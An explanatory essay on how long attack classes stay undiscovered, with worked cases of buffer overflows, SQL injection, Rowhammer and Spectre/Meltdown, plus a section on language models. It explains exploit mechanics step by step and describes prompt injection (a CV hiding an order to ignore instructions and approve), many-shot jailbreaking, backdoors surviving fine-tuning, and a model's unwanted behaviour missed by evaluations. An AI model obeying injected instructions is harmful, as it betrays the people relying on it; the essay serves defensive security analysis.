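# How long attack classes stay hidden after the design that makes them possible

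## What a discovery lag is

A discovery lag is the time from the first wide use of a design to the discovery of a family of attacks that the design makes possible. It can last decades. Since the 1990s, processors have executed instructions speculatively, before it is clear whether a program needs them. Researchers did not publish Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that exploit this practice, until 2018.

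The idea comes from computer security. It matters for AI because developers keep putting new kinds of systems into wide use, and people judge their safety partly by what has gone wrong so far. If little has gone wrong, the systems may have few dangers, or nobody may have found them yet. Past lags are among the few hard data on how long a danger can go unnoticed.

### One flaw and a whole class

Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A carelessly written site builds each query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, and so read or change other people's records. An online shop with such a form has a flaw that its programmers can repair in an afternoon. The general trick, called SQL injection, is an attack class, meaning a family of attacks that share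 one underlying cause.

Security catalogues list individual flaws separately from types of mistake. A publicly reported flaw in a real product gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, while the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the types of mistake. Each CWE entry cites CVE records as observed examples, according to MITRE's *New to CWE*. One entry covers passwords written directly into a product's code and has examples from many products.

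*Categorically Unsafe Software*, written by Lord, Cable and Zabierek for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, urges software makers to prevent whole classes of defects instead of fixing defects one at a time. It also reports that most of the 13 types of defect that a 2007 paper called unforgivable were still on a list of stubborn weaknesses in 2023. A discovery lag measures how long people were unaware of a class, but they can remain exposed to it for much longer because discovering a class does not end the danger.

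An enabling feature is the design choice without which an attack class could not exist. For SQL injection, it is sending commands and data to the database in one string of text. An enabling feature may work exactly as its designers intended, in which case a tester who compares the product with its specification will find nothing wrong. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, concede that people may disagree about whether something is a feature or a vulnerability.

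The discovery lag is a property of the attack class, and its dates can be far from those of any individual flaw. Suppose a feature comes into wide use in 2000 and somebody discovers the attack class it makes possible in 2015. The discovery lag is then fifteen years. If a product shipped in 2010 and its own flaw was found in 2018, that flaw stayed hidden for eight years, the last three of them after the field knew what to look for. A flaw in a product that shipped in 2020 might stay hidden for only a month, because testers by then check for it routinely. An average over individual flaws therefore largely measures how long it takes to find another example of a known class.

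"Attack" is too narrow a term for AI because it implies an attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the classification of attacks on AI from the US standards institute NIST, explicitly excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. The wider term, failure class, means a family of failures with one cause, whether or not an attacker is involved. In July 2026 the AI developer OpenAI described a case with no attacker. It had designed a model to work on its own for very long periods, and during limited, monitored internal use, staff observed unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had not captured. They paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what they had seen, and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access.

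### The life of a flaw

Schneier (2000), in *Full Disclosure and the Window of Exposure*, gave the name "window of exposure" to the whole period during which a flaw leaves users open to attack. The window lasts until the vendor has repaired the flaw and users have installed the repair. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, mark five dates within this period.

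1. A developer introduces the flaw. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh start the clock only once the product may reach users, so internal development and testing do not count. Even one flaw can lack a single birthday: Alexopoulos and colleagues cite a flaw in Linux's Bluetooth drivers that went back to five separate changes spread over eight years.
2. Someone finds it. The finder may be a researcher or a criminal, and may tell nobody, which is why the date of the original discovery is often impossible to know. Several people can also find the same flaw at different times.
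3. Someone discloses it, perhaps to the vendor alone, perhaps on a public mailing list. Under an embargo, the details stay private until a repair is ready.
4. The vendor releases a fix. Many projects publish the fix and the disclosure together.
5. The last vulnerable machine receives the fix, or goes out of service. This can take very long. In one case that Arbaugh and his co-authors followed, a flaw in a small web-server program became public in February 1996 and a correction followed within weeks, yet intrusions through it continued until November 1998.

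Flaws do not always go through all five events. Introduction, discovery and disclosure must come in that order, but the later events can come in any order, and a vendor who silently repairs a flaw skips public disclosure. A flaw can also disappear before anyone recognises it. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a memory error that entered Linux in 2015, disappeared about a year later when a developer tidied the code, and returned six months after that with a new function.

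The discovery lag of an attack class is the time from when the enabling feature comes into wide use to when somebody discovers the class. Discovery might mean the first written hint, the first working attack or general recognition by vendors. The lag corresponds to the time between a single flaw's introduction and its discovery, but applies to a whole class. It excludes any later time spent keeping the discovery secret, developing a fix or installing it.

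Most studies measure a slightly different interval. Alexopoulos and colleagues measure a flaw's lifetime, which lasts until the fix and averages about four years. In *The Secret Life of CVEs*, Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2023) found a median of 34 days from the first public trace of a flaw to its repair, though they counted only repairs made within a year. The two figures come from different collections of software, so one can't safely be subtracted from the other, but the large difference between them suggests that most of a flaw's life in the code passes before the public knows of it.

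It is harder to say how much of that time passes before anyone knows about the class. Przymus and colleagues had no means of checking dates of introduction or discovery on a large scale, and someone who finds a class and keeps quiet leaves no record of when they found it. A lag that ends with the first publication is therefore an upper limit on how long the class was unknown to everyone, since somebody may have been using it for years before then.

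### Side channels

Some attack classes depend on a side channel, which is information that leaks through timing, power use or another physical effect instead of the intended output. Zaidenberg and Resh give an example in *Timing and side channel attacks*. A spy who wants to know whether the Pentagon is planning an attack could try to recruit an insider, or he could ask the local pizza delivery drivers, who notice when many people stay late at the office several days in a row. The drivers have been given no documents and don't know the plan, but they can tell him that something unusual is happening.

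In a computer, the counterpart of the pizza order is a running time, an amount of memory or a change in power consumption. According to NIST's *side channel* glossary entry, attackers usually use it to learn sensitive information such as a cryptographic key. Ordinary testing is badly suited to finding such leaks because testers check whether a program gives the right answer, and a program that leaks this way still does.

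### Language models and their features

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer first trains it on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The developer then trains it on human-written examples and human judgements so that it answers helpfully and declines harmful requests. Deployment begins when users get access through a chat window, through an interface that other companies build products on, or by downloading the model. Developers then keep adding features because customers want them, and any of these could turn out to be an enabling feature.

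The most basic design feature that makes attacks possible is that the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the model has to read all arrive as plain text in the same stream. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C illustrates prompt injection with a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. Vassilev and colleagues see a flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection, since data and instructions share a channel. David C finds the comparison dangerous because a database handles commands and data differently, which lets programmers enforce the separation, while a model only predicts the next token. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

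Long inputs are a different sort of feature because they arrived gradually. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), models at the start of 2023 could take in about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay; by April 2024 some could take in a million or more. Anthropic, which develops such models, found that longer inputs made a new class of attacks on safety training feasible. Researchers had already studied short versions of the technique, which were much weaker. Kim, Lee and colleagues later reported in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that length was the main factor, and that even meaningless filler could get past a model's safeguards. If so, a user with a very long, innocent document might trigger the same weakness by accident, and the attack class would be part of a wider class of failures.

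Tools let a model's output cause actions, for example running code, sending an email or calling another program. An AI agent works in a loop, feeding the result of each action back into its input. This makes prompt injection more dangerous, because a hostile sentence on a web page can now lead to an action as well as a bad answer. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

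Fine-tuning lets customers adjust a model's behaviour with further training. An attacker with the same access can train away the model's refusals. Customers who fine-tune a poisoned model are also at risk. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, survived such fine-tuning.

Competing models share these features, so they can share the resulting failures. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) points to flaws that transfer from one provider's system to another's. Such a transfer is a good sign that the flaw belongs to a class of attacks and isn't just one company's mistake.

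### What a quiet period shows

If attack classes can stay hidden for years in systems that experts study, what can we conclude when a new AI system has been in use for a while and no serious new failure class has appeared?

How much a period without discoveries should reassure an observer depends on how fast attack classes are usually found. Suppose an observer thinks it 50 percent likely that a system contains one serious undiscovered attack class, and two years pass without anyone finding one. If such a class would have had a 90 percent chance of being found in that time, the observer's estimate should drop to about 9 percent. If the chance was only 10 percent, the estimate should drop only slightly, to about 47 percent.

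A lack of reported attacks may also reflect poor reporting. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* describes the practices for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI as far behind those of software security, so a user who finds a new failure may have no obvious place to report it. Clean test results before release don't rule out hidden failures either. OpenAI accepts that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use, and its own case supports this. But the same case suggests that not every lag is long, because close monitoring exposed the behaviour while use was still limited.

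Case histories from processors, cryptography and network protocols can show that long discovery lags occur even under expert scrutiny, and what finally ended them. They are a poor guide to the typical lag because people write histories of the striking cases. Statistics on single flaws provide thousands of data points, but mostly about known mistakes reappearing.

Simultaneous discoveries help explain why a lag lasted as long as it did. When two groups find the same attack class within months of each other, after years in which nobody reported it, a missing technique may have just become available, and more searching earlier might have achieved little. The number of follow-on attacks found after the first disclosure can show how much of the class was still undiscovered at that point.

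Records from deployed language models come closest to the systems in question, but they cover only a few years and only the failures that have already been found. Timed experiments can also account for flaws that nobody finds, because researchers plant the flaws themselves and then measure how long people or programs take to find them.

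## Choosing the start and end dates

The length of a discovery lag depends on its start and end dates, and people can choose both in several ways, which can change the result by decades. *Reaction to New Security Threat Class* (Elovici and Rokach, 2014) lists the year in which each of five kinds of attack first appeared, to find out how fast researchers and companies respond to new kinds. Its text dates phishing, the theft of passwords through fraudulent messages, to 1996, when the word turned up in a hacker newsgroup, but its table dates it to 1987, citing an older conference paper on system security. The first patent application on phishing came in 2004, so industry took either eight or seventeen years to respond.

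### Three end dates

The first hint is the earliest public text that describes the danger, whether or not anyone acted on it. Its date is the one to use when asking whether people could have known. But hints are much easier to spot in hindsight. Someone who already understands an attack can search old manuals until a sentence fits, and someone else may later find an even older one, so the date tends to get earlier. Using this date is also a little unfair to readers of the time, who had to pick that warning out from many others that came to nothing.

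The first demonstration is the earliest working attack or reproducible failure on record. Its date is the best one for comparing attack classes because other people can repeat the demonstration, which leaves less to dispute. People can still disagree about what counts as "working", since a researcher may show that a program can corrupt memory a year before somebody uses the corruption to take over a computer.

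Mainstream recognition is the date by which vendors and practitioners treat the class as a problem they have to fix. This date matters most to users, since few of them get any protection before it. It is also the vaguest, because an industry changes its mind gradually and in response to incentives as well as knowledge. For the other four classes in Elovici and Rokach's table, the first patent application came two to six years after the first report, and Elovici and Rokach suggest that companies were waiting for evidence of demand. A long lag to recognition can mean that an attack was hard to find, or that everyone knew about it and fixing it didn't pay.

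The first demonstration is the sensible default end date for measuring how long an attack class stayed hidden. Using the first hint would often end the period while almost everyone was still unaware of the attack, and using mainstream recognition would add years when the attack was public but vendors were slow to respond.

### Rules for choosing

The start date is at least as difficult to choose as the end date. These rules won't settle every case, but they make it harder to pick dates to suit a conclusion.

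1. Be strict about the enabling feature. One that only makes the attack easier doesn't count.
2. Ignore prototypes. A design that exists in three laboratories has few people examining it and hardly any victims.
3. If the feature changed gradually, start when it had changed enough for the attack to work, and give the lag from the original design as well.
4. Keep the class equally broad at both ends. Anyone who accepts an old, general warning as the first hint should also start from the old, general design that it warned about.
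5. If no single event marks a date, find the last year in which it clearly hadn't happened yet and the first year in which it clearly had.

### Buffer overflows

A buffer is a block of memory that a program sets aside for data, for example 16 bytes for a name. *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit* (Aleph One, 1996), published in the hacker magazine *Phrack*, explained what can happen when the data is longer than the buffer. When a program calls a function, it stores the address of the instruction to return to afterwards. This address sits in memory close to the function's buffers. If the function copies in text without checking the length, any excess runs past the end of the buffer and replaces the address.

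Aleph One's example program copies 255 letter As into a 16-byte buffer. The extra As overwrite the return address. A computer stores each A as the hexadecimal number 41, so the program tries to continue at address 41414141, which lies outside its own memory, and crashes. An attacker would instead fill the buffer with machine instructions and overwrite the return address with the buffer's location, so that the program runs those instructions. Cowan, Wagle and colleagues write in *Buffer Overflows* that the usual target is a program with high privileges, because whoever controls it can control the whole machine.

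The usual candidate for the first hint is James P. Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. Shostack + Friends' *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) quotes the passage, which describes a function in one operating system of the time that moved data between system and user memory without checking the addresses properly. A user could therefore overwrite parts of the monitor (the program that ran the machine), insert his own code and "seize control of the machine".

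Shostack + Friends takes this as proof that people understood stack-smashing overflows by 1972. That reading is slightly generous, because the passage describes the missing check, the overwritten memory and the injected code, but doesn't mention a stack or a return address. The user also does the damage by supplying a bad address rather than too much data. 1972 is a good date for the first hint of the broad class of attacks in which unchecked copying lets a user overwrite memory, but the passage describes only a precursor to stack smashing in the narrow sense.

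The first widely noticed demonstration of a buffer overflow attack was the Morris worm of November 1988. Robert T. Morris, a computer science student, wrote a program that copied itself from machine to machine and nearly shut down the internet. It spread partly through a buffer overflow in an unsafe function that was then very widely used, according to the overview *Buffer Overflows*.

Security people still disagree about how many of them knew of overflows before the 1988 worm. On the worm's eighteenth anniversary, a contributor to the Full Disclosure mailing list concluded that overflows had not been well known even inside the security community. Blue Boar (2006) replied that at least some communities knew of and exploited them by 1972, and pointed to Anderson's study. If so, the first demonstration may be sixteen years older than the worm. But the study's passage about the monitor only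 describes what a user could do and doesn't record a break-in, so 1988 is the safer date.

Mainstream recognition took longer still. In the November 1996 *Phrack* article, Aleph One reported a large increase over the previous few months in the overflows people were finding and exploiting, and listed half a dozen recent examples, including one in the mail program sendmail. Shostack + Friends credits this open discussion with getting defences built into compilers and operating systems. Cowan and colleagues called the overflow the "Vulnerability of the Decade" in their subtitle. Mainstream recognition therefore dates from about 1996 at the earliest, eight years after the worm and twenty-four after Anderson.

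The choice of start date can't reduce that spread of twenty-four years, but it does affect what the first hint means. Most famous overflows occurred in programs written in C, which was just emerging in 1972 and spread in the late 1970s. The lag to the first hint is negative if counted from the spread of C, because a written warning about unchecked copying existed before programmers widely adopted a language that left the checking to them. Under the fourth rule, though, a warning about operating systems in general should be counted from an earlier date, around the mid-1960s, when computers that several users shared at once became common and users first had each other's data to attack.

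### SQL injection, worked through

To show how SQL injection works, rain.forest.puppy (1998), in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, used the example of an online phone directory. The visitor types in a number, and the site puts it into a query that looks up the matching entry:

`SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE phone=5551212`

Now suppose that the visitor types `5551212 SELECT * FROM table1` into the same box. The site pastes this in as before, and the database receives:

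`SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE phone=5551212 SELECT * FROM table1`

Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 accepted several commands in a row, so it ran both, and the second one read a table the visitor was not supposed to see. If the site's own query continued after the visitor's text, the visitor could add two hyphens to make the database ignore the rest of the line. Some sites had partial protection because Microsoft's software doubled any quotation marks in the visitor's input, which stopped the visitor from closing a piece of quoted text early. But a number has no quotation marks around it, so the phone directory was still vulnerable. The second command can also destroy data, as in Joel on Software's *What's a SQL Injection Bug?* (2006), where it deletes every account in the database.

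The first rule sets the start date at the point when the enabling feature came into wide use, and 1995 fits it better than 1993. Browsers could send forms to a website from about 1993, but injection also requires a database, and tools that made it easy to connect a site to one, such as Cold Fusion, appeared around 1995. Some programmers had connected forms to databases by hand before then.

It seems reasonable to start when web forms let strangers supply text for SQL queries, though there are arguments for a later or an earlier date. The start would be later if the enabling feature were the ability to run several commands in a row. Jeff Forristal, who wrote as rain.forest.puppy, recalled in an interview for eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* that few websites in the late 1990s used a full SQL Server database and many used the simpler Microsoft Access. The feature would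 therefore hardly have been in wide use when he wrote, and the lag would be about zero. But it only makes the attack easier, because an attacker can also do harm with a single command, for instance by changing its conditions so that it returns every record. The argument for an earlier start is that office programs built SQL queries out of typed text before the web existed. Their users were mostly employees, however, while a web form accepts text from anybody in the world.

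The end dates are unusually clear. Forristal's article appeared in *Phrack* on Christmas Day 1998, and eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary 11 Years of SQL Injection* (2009) reports that people believe it to be the first public mention. Elovici and Rokach also give two dates here, 1996 in their text and 1998 in their table, and cite Forristal's article for both. The article mentions no incident from 1996, so 1998 is the better date. Forristal wrote of "piggybacking" commands and never used the name SQL injection, so a search for that name would miss his article.

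The article explains the danger and supplies input that works, so it is both the first hint and the first demonstration. If a stricter standard requires an attack on a real site, the date is February 2000, when Forristal described in *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, 2000) how he had broken into a security website through its forum software.

Mainstream recognition was slower, coming between 2001 and 2003. Before the article came out, a colleague of Forristal's had told Microsoft about the problem, and Microsoft answered that it wasn't one. In 2001, Litchfield wrote in *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages* that the flaw was still all too common, and blamed programmers' poor understanding or even complete ignorance of it. By April 2003, an eWeek columnist wrote in *Inoculating Yourself Against SQL Injection* that the practice was widely known to be unsafe, and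 admitted he had done it himself.

If the start date is 1995, the lag is three years to Forristal's article, five to the break-in and eight to recognition, assuming recognition came in 2003. Starting in 1993 adds two years to each figure. With either start date, somebody published the attack class within about five years of the feature's arrival. Even with the 1993 start, seven of the ten years to recognition passed before the break-in.

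Criminals were even slower than vendors. In 2009 a manager at IBM's security research group told eWeek that criminals had learned to exploit SQL injection broadly only in the previous year or year and a half, about a decade after a magazine had printed the instructions. They had plenty of targets before then, since a 2006 survey cited by Joel on Software found the flaw in 11.3 percent of web applications. So an absence of mass attacks is poor evidence that an attack class is unknown, let alone that it doesn't exist.

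### Rowhammer

Rowhammer is an attack on DRAM, the main memory in almost all modern computers. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells leak, so the computer has to refresh them, normally every 64 milliseconds. The cells are arranged in rows, and reading anything in a row activates the whole row, which slightly disturbs the rows on either side. If a program activates one row often enough before the next refresh, some cells in the neighbouring rows lose so much charge that their bits flip. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to access by repeatedly reading its own data.

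In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Kim, Daly and colleagues tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers. They wrote a known pattern into each module, activated its rows repeatedly at close to the maximum rate, and read the contents back. Bits had flipped in 110 modules, or 85 percent, including every module from 2012 and 2013. In the most sensitive of three modules they examined closely, 139,000 activations between refreshes were enough to flip a bit.

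They also tried it on ordinary computers. A short program alternated between reading two addresses in different rows, clearing the processor's cache each time so that every read went to memory. It flipped more than 16,000 bits on each of three Intel systems and 59 on an AMD system. A second program that read only one address flipped none, because the row stayed open and the memory didn't need to activate it again.

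Rowhammer stayed hidden for four years, counting from the dense DRAM chips of 2010 to the 2014 paper by Kim and colleagues. The attack became possible because manufacturers kept shrinking the memory cells. The oldest vulnerable modules in the paper's sample dated from the middle of 2010. For each manufacturer, Kim and colleagues found a date before which none of its modules failed and after which almost all did, and these dates coincided with new versions of the chips. Counting from 1970, when Intel released the first commercial DRAM chip, the 1103, would give a lag of 44 years and make Rowhammer one of the longest-hidden attack classes in computing. But chips from 1970 had much larger cells with more space between them, and there is no reason to think the attack would have worked on them.

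The 2010 date is uncertain because only two of the 129 modules were older, and both came from the manufacturer whose modules became vulnerable last. Testing a hundred modules from 2008 and 2009 might turn up a few that fail. But an error of a year or two matters little next to the forty years between the two possible start dates.

Each of those dates is a reasonable choice. People used vulnerable memory for roughly four years before anyone published the problem, and they had trusted the general design for forty-four. That trust may have been part of the trouble, because decades of working chips could not show that the next, denser generation would work. Manufacturers had known since the 1103 that cells can disturb each other, and they screened their chips for it. One of the factory tests that Kim and colleagues cite, called "hammer", writes to each cell a thousand times to see whether its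 neighbours change. That is less than a hundredth of the 139,000 activations needed to cause errors in the most sensitive module.

The end dates lie closer together, but they need some care. Texts about disturbed cells are about as old as DRAM. The early ones don't count as the first hint, because they describe a manufacturing defect and not something a program could cause on purpose in a finished product. Intel filed patent applications on "row hammer" in 2012, but they did not become public until 2014. Kim and colleagues mention a test-equipment company that used the term in 2013, which makes 2013 a fair date for the first public hint.

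The 2014 paper could have come out earlier. Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, recalls that his group began its experiments in the summer of 2012 and submitted a paper in May 2013, which the conference rejected. Another conference accepted a stronger version for 2014, though two of the six reviewers still voted against it. Getting the finding through peer review therefore accounts for about a year of the public lag.

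The paper counts as a first demonstration because the definition includes reproducible failures. Kim and colleagues did not take over a computer, but they thought it possible "with some engineering effort" and left it to others. Many readers did not see the security risk. On Christmas Eve 2014, a developer named Machek described the result to the Linux kernel mailing list as a problem of unreliable memory, mentioning bit errors and saying that older modules seemed to do better. According to the summary of the 2015 Black Hat talk *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges*, most people still saw only a reliability problem because the element of chance made an attack seem impractical.

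Seaborn and Dullien (2015) described two working attacks in a March post on Google's Project Zero blog. The more serious one let an ordinary Linux program read and write all of the computer's memory. An operating system keeps page tables, which record the parts of memory that each program may use. The attacking program first made the system fill most of the memory with page tables. It then hammered until a bit flipped in one of them, so that an entry pointed to another of the program's own page tables. The program could then edit that table and give itself access to any part of memory. Chance was less of an obstacle than people had assumed, because the same cells tend to flip each time and an attacker can look for useful ones in advance. Bits flipped in 15 of the 29 laptops Seaborn and Dullien tested, including the only one from 2010.

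Seaborn and Dullien think that more public discussion by the manufacturers would have exposed the security problem sooner, and they have a good case. A 2003 paper had already shown how to use random memory errors to break out of a Java virtual machine, which is meant to confine a program. Security researchers who wrote exploits knew that flipped bits were dangerous, but most of what chip engineers knew about bits flipping was not public.

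Vendors began treating Rowhammer as a security problem in 2015, soon after the attacks appeared. Mutlu reports that almost all system vendors increased the refresh rate on machines already in use, and Apple acknowledged the research in a 2015 security update. Later variants got around some of the defences.

### The three cases compared

The table gives each lag in whole calendar years, with the end date in brackets. The start dates for buffer overflows and SQL injection are approximate.

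| Attack class and start date | First hint | First demonstration | Mainstream recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflows, from shared computers (about 1965) | 7 years (1972) | 23 years (1988) | 31 years (1996) |
| Buffer overflows, from the spread of C (about 1978) | 6 years before the start (1972) | 10 years (1988) | 18 years (1996) |
| SQL injection, from web forms (about 1993) | 5 years (1998) | 5 years (1998) | 10 years (2003) |
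| SQL injection, from database-backed sites (about 1995) | 3 years (1998) | 3 years (1998) | 8 years (2003) |
| Rowhammer, from the first DRAM chips (1970) | 43 years (2013) | 44 years (2014) | 45 years (2015) |
| Rowhammer, from dense chips (2010) | 3 years (2013) | 4 years (2014) | 5 years (2015) |

All of these end dates could be too late if people knew about the attacks earlier and kept them secret. Engineers at Intel knew about Rowhammer by 2012, which would halve the lag from the dense chips to two years. If Blue Boar is right that people were exploiting overflows by 1972, the first demonstration came at least sixteen years before the worm. Nobody knows whether a visitor to an online shop discovered SQL injection in 1996 and didn't disclose it.

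Well-known attack classes don't always stay hidden for long. With the start dates that best fit the rules, SQL injection was first demonstrated after three years and Rowhammer after four, and both are among the best-known attack classes in computing. People who write about discovery lags usually quote cases such as Spectre, which took around two decades.

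## Speculative execution and Spectre

Spectre and Meltdown are possible because a processor undoes only some of the effects of speculatively run instructions when it discards them. Engineers had good reasons to build processors this way, and the basic ideas behind the design had been public for decades.

### How processors save time

Processors are much faster than main memory, so they keep copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. A cache stores data in blocks called lines, usually of 64 bytes. *FLUSH+RELOAD* (Yarom and Falkner, 2014) reports that on one desktop computer, a read from main memory nearly always took 270 to 290 cycles, or ticks of the processor's clock. A read from the nearest cache took 44 cycles, including the overhead of measuring. Programs on the same processor share caches. One program can't look up what another has put there, but it can time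 its own reads, and a fast read means that the data was already in the cache.

Out-of-order execution is another way to avoid waiting. If one instruction has to wait for memory, the processor runs later ones that don't depend on it. It makes results final only in the program's original order, a step called retirement, so the outcome is the same as if it had run everything in sequence. Robert Tomasulo developed a method for this in 1967.

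Decisions in a program make it harder for the processor to run ahead. A banking program might check that a customer has enough money before it makes a payment, and the balance may still be on its way from memory. The processor predicts the outcome from a record of how such decisions went before, which is called branch prediction. It then saves its current state and starts on the predicted path. A correct prediction gains hundreds of cycles, and after a wrong one the processor discards the work and returns to the saved state. Intel's Skylake processors can have up to 224 instructions in progress at once, according to *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019).

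When the processor returns to the saved state, it restores the registers, which hold the values it is working on, but not the cache. Any data that a discarded instruction fetched is still in the cache.

### Spectre step by step

Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, explain the simplest form of the attack, known as variant 1, with two lines of code:

```
if (x < array1_size)
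   y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

Here `array1` is a list of numbers, `array1_size` is its length, and `x` is a position in the list requested from outside the program. The first line checks that the position exists. The second line takes the number at that position, multiplies it by 256, and uses the result as the position to read in a large table, `array2`. The multiplication spaces out the reads so that each possible number leads to a different cache line.

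Suppose this code is part of a program that also holds a password beginning with T, which computers store as the number 84. The attacker can run his own program on the same machine and call the victim's code with any `x`.

1. The attacker trains the predictor. He calls the code several times with valid positions, so that the check succeeds and the processor comes to predict success. The demonstration program by Kocher and colleagues makes five valid calls for each malicious one.
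2. He removes `array1_size` and `array2` from the cache. The processor will now have to wait for main memory before it can finish the check.
3. He makes the victim read out of bounds. He sets `x` to the address of the password minus the address where `array1` starts, so that position `x` of the list is the first letter of the password. While the processor waits for `array1_size`, it assumes that the check will succeed, reads the letter and gets 84.
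4. The discarded work leaves a trace. Since 84 times 256 is 21,504, the processor fetches place 21,504 of `array2` and a copy goes into the cache. Then `array1_size` arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards everything it did after the check except for the copy in the cache.
5. The attacker times the cache. He reads all 256 possible places in `array2` and measures how long each takes. Only the one for 84 is fast, so the letter is a T.

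The attacker then raises `x` by one and repeats this for the next letter. Unoptimised code read about 10 kilobytes a second this way on a laptop. If he cannot access `array2`, he can time another call to the victim's code with a valid position, or watch for his own data being pushed out of the cache.

Unlike a buffer overflow, Spectre works on code that contains no mistake in the usual sense. The victim's programmer included the bounds check, and it gives the right answer every time.

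Kocher and colleagues also wrote a version in JavaScript, which websites run in visitors' browsers. This version read private memory from the browser running it. JavaScript has no command for clearing the cache, so they read about 2,000 other addresses to push the old data out. Chrome had made its timer less precise to discourage timing attacks, so they had a second thread repeatedly change a number in shared memory and used that number as a clock.

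In variant 2, the attacker makes the processor mispredict where a program will jump next. Programs look up the destinations of some jumps while running, and the processor predicts these destinations from earlier jumps. Programs on the same core can share the record of those jumps. The attacker makes similar jumps in his own program until the processor predicts the destination he wants. When the victim program makes its jump, the processor speculatively runs the instructions at that destination. These instructions must already be in the victim's memory, but this is a minor obstacle because ordinary programs load megabytes of shared code. Kocher and colleagues found a suitable pair of instructions in a standard library of both Windows 8 and Windows 10.

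### How Meltdown differs

Meltdown does not rely on the victim's code. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can normally access all of a computer's memory. Before 2018, operating systems mapped the kernel's memory into every program's address space to make switching between the program and the kernel fast. They relied on a permission setting in the processor to keep programs from reading that memory. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed that a program could read it anyway.

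The attacking program reads a forbidden address. The processor raises an exception, an error that normally ends the program, but only when the instruction retires. Before then, on vulnerable chips, the instructions that follow can use the forbidden byte. They multiply it by 4,096 and read the corresponding place in the attacker's own array. They must leave their trace in the cache before the exception takes effect. The attacker can let a second process do the reading and crash, or have his program catch the error and carry on. He then times reads of the array's 256 possible places, as in Spectre. Lipp and colleagues read up to 503 kilobytes a second this way, and the data could include passwords from any other program on the machine.

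In a Spectre attack, the victim's program reads memory it is allowed to read, and the attacker has to find suitable code in that program, whereas in a Meltdown attack the attacker's own program reads memory it is not allowed to read. Operating systems could therefore stop Meltdown by no longer mapping most of the kernel's memory into ordinary programs. Some of the Meltdown researchers had already built such a defence, KAISER, for a different purpose. KAISER does not protect against Spectre, which also works on more makes of processor, including AMD's.

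Spectre and Meltdown belong to one class if the underlying cause is that discarded instructions leave readable traces. Meltdown also depends on a permission check that takes effect too late, and a chip without that fault can still be vulnerable to Spectre. Spectre's enabling feature is therefore as old as speculative execution, but Meltdown's may not be.

### The path from 1995 to 2016

The Pentium Pro, which went on sale in November 1995, brought out-of-order and speculative execution to Intel's main line of processors. In May of that year, Sibert, Porras and Lindell (1995) had warned in *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture* that hardware protection received far less scrutiny than software protection. They thought this was harder to justify as hardware grew more complex, and gave examples of design subtleties and of reported errors in some chips. Their warning was a reason to look for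 security problems inside processors, but it was too general to count as the first hint of Spectre. Anyone who acted on it would still have needed a way to observe work that a processor had discarded.

Ten years later, Colin Percival's *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit* (2005) gave a practical way to read traces in a cache. Intel's Pentium 4 could run two threads, or streams of instructions, on one core at once, and the threads shared the core's caches. Percival's spy program filled the cache with its own data and repeatedly timed how long it took to read that data back. Whenever the other thread used the cache, it pushed out some of the spy's data, which made those reads slower. Two cooperating programs could use this effect to pass about 400 kilobytes a second to each other. When the other thread was running the encryption library OpenSSL with a secret key, the spy could recover about 310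 of the 512 bits in each of two secret numbers, enough to break the key.

Percival's method showed an attacker only which parts of the cache a program used in its normal work. The attacker could learn a secret only if it affected which addresses the program used, as the key did in OpenSSL. The attacker had no way to make the program use addresses that depended on a secret of the attacker's choice. Spectre provides one by steering the program's speculative execution. Researchers had also studied branch predictors before Spectre, and Kocher and colleagues cite two papers from 2007 on using branch prediction to attack cryptographic software.

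By 2013, operating systems had begun to load the kernel at a random place in memory, so that an attacker who found a flaw in it would not know which address to target. *Practical Timing Side Channel Attacks Against Kernel Space ASLR* (2013), by Hund, Willems and Holz, showed how to find the kernel by timing. In one of their methods, a program tries to use a kernel address and the processor blocks the access, but the time this takes depends on whether anything is stored there. The processor evidently carried out much of a forbidden read before it checked the permission, which is also what makes Meltdown possible. According to the slides for the paper, the method worked on all the machines they tested except the one with an AMD chip, and AMD's processors later appeared to be immune to Meltdown as well. Hund and colleagues could find the kernel's location but could not read the contents of its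 memory.

Flush+Reload made reading the cache much more precise. Yarom and Falkner posted the technique in July 2013 and presented it at a conference in August 2014. The spy program removes a specific line from all the caches with the `clflush` instruction, waits a moment and reads the line again. A fast read means that another program used that line in the meantime. Percival's spy had to share a core with its victim, but this one could run on a different core or even in a separate virtual machine. From there it recovered on average 96.7 percent of a key's bits by watching a single use of the key. The Spectre and Meltdown demonstrations both use Flush+Reload to read out the stolen byte, and Yarom co-authored both papers.

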